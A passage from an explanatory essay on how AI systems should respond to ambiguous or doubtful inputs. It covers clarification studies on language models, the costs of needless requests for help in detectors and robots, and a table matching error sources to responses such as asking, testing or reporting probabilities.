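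Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of questions, clarification raised accuracy by 5 to 17.5 percentage points, averaging 9.5. On one set, Qwen 2.5 7B went from 48.6% to 59.4%. The probe separated vague from original questions almost perfectly for this model, so 59.4% must be close to its accuracy on the original questions. Clarification removed only about a fifth of its errors on the vague ones. In the other tests, it removed 8% to 40%, so most errors remained even when the models had all the details.

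These gains are probably larger than a real system would achieve. A patient at home may not know her blood pressure or what a physical examination would find. The probe may also have learned to distinguish the style of exam questions from GPT-4o's plainer wording, which would not help it recognise a vague question from a patient. And because the accuracy test contained only vague questions, a program that asked for clarification every time would have done about as well.

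Tang and colleagues consider a clarification useful only if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also valid for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it does not clarify a question about who voiced the snake. They also treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, so asking whether the user saw the 1967 film in a cinema or on television would not help.

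They then based a rule on how many valid answers a particular model can supply. The model should decline to answer if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. Their method, which first works out the list of answers, chose between these actions better in most tests than simply prompting models to choose. Explaining the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement.

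These trials measured whether the model chose the right action, not whether the user got the right answer. For example, a model that knows only the 1967 *Jungle Book* film follows the rule by answering without asking, but a user who meant the 2016 film still gets a wrong answer. The model could avoid misleading that user by saying that its answer is for the 1967 film.

Requests to write code can be unclear in the same way. Tang and colleagues also tested 96 ambiguous database requests, each of which needs a different query for each meaning. With GPT-5.5, their method recovered exactly the right set of answers for only 12.5% of the requests. A program that used these sets to write clarifying questions would often leave out a valid meaning or include a wrong one.

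In larger software tasks, the missing detail may be known only to the person who set the task, like the function name that one SWE-bench Verified test required. A programmer could not have worked out the name through skill alone, but could have got it by asking one question. Coding agents have nobody to ask in this benchmark, so its scores don't measure how much asking would help.

### The costs of asking

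Even a fairly good detector leads to many needless questions if ambiguous cases are rare. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the detector catches 90% of the ambiguous cases and wrongly flags 10% of the clear ones. The specialist then receives 90 ambiguous and 90 clear cases, so half the work is unnecessary. Detectors of ambiguous questions are often much weaker. One might catch 60% of the ambiguous cases and flag 40% of the clear ones, so the specialist would receive 420 cases, 360 of them clear.

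If the specialist gets 5% of the ambiguous cases and 2% of the clear ones wrong, this weak detector still reduces the errors from 58 to 37. But that assumes the specialist stays attentive. If seeing so many easy cases makes the specialist careless enough to get 8% of the clear ones wrong, there are about 22 more errors, which cancels the whole benefit.

Hoque and colleagues studied how much robots' requests for help burden the people who answer them. Ten volunteers each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With SafeDAgger, an older method, the robots asked for help 22 times per session on average and completed 3 tasks, while the volunteers found 18 pairs of cards. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots asked 8 times and completed 9 tasks, and the volunteers found 33 pairs. The volunteers found SafeDAgger more frustrating and felt that its robots kept asking in very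 similar situations. They also found it frustrating to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. The study was too short to show whether people who get needless requests for months begin to answer without looking.

Helpers may also be wrong about the same cases as the model, as the dermatologists were about most of the skin lesions that had misled all five networks. If a model and a doctor both judge a melanoma to be a harmless mole because it looks like one, the second opinion appears to confirm the error. A hospital that measured success by how often doctors agreed with the model would count this case in its favour.

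### Choosing a response

The right response to a doubtful case depends on what could correct the error:

| Source of the error | Would another look at the same input help? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input, and somebody knows the missing fact | No | Ask that person |
| Ambiguous input, and a test could supply the missing fact | No | Measure again or run the test |
| Ambiguous input, and nobody can find out in time | No | Report the probabilities |
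| Wrong label on a clear input | Yes | Correct the label |
| Clear familiar error | Usually | Hand the case to a person and improve the model |
| Novel input that belongs to the task | Yes, if the person knows that kind of input | Hand it to a specialist and keep the label for training |
| Novel input that does not belong to the task | No | Refuse it |

A system can seldom determine which row applies. High softmax uncertainty about a familiar input could mean that the input is ambiguous or that the model is poor. Developers can find out which is more common by having several people judge a sample of such cases independently. If the people mostly agree, the cases are probably clear and the model needs improvement. If they disagree, more readers of the same kind are unlikely to resolve the ambiguity, and the money is better spent on a test or a question.

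Sometimes nobody needs to resolve the ambiguity, because every plausible answer calls for the same action, as in the Tempe crash. In other cases, the probabilities are enough to choose an action. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above about 2%. The doctor would therefore order one if a program reported a 10% chance, but might send the patient home if it reported only its most probable diagnosis, "mole".
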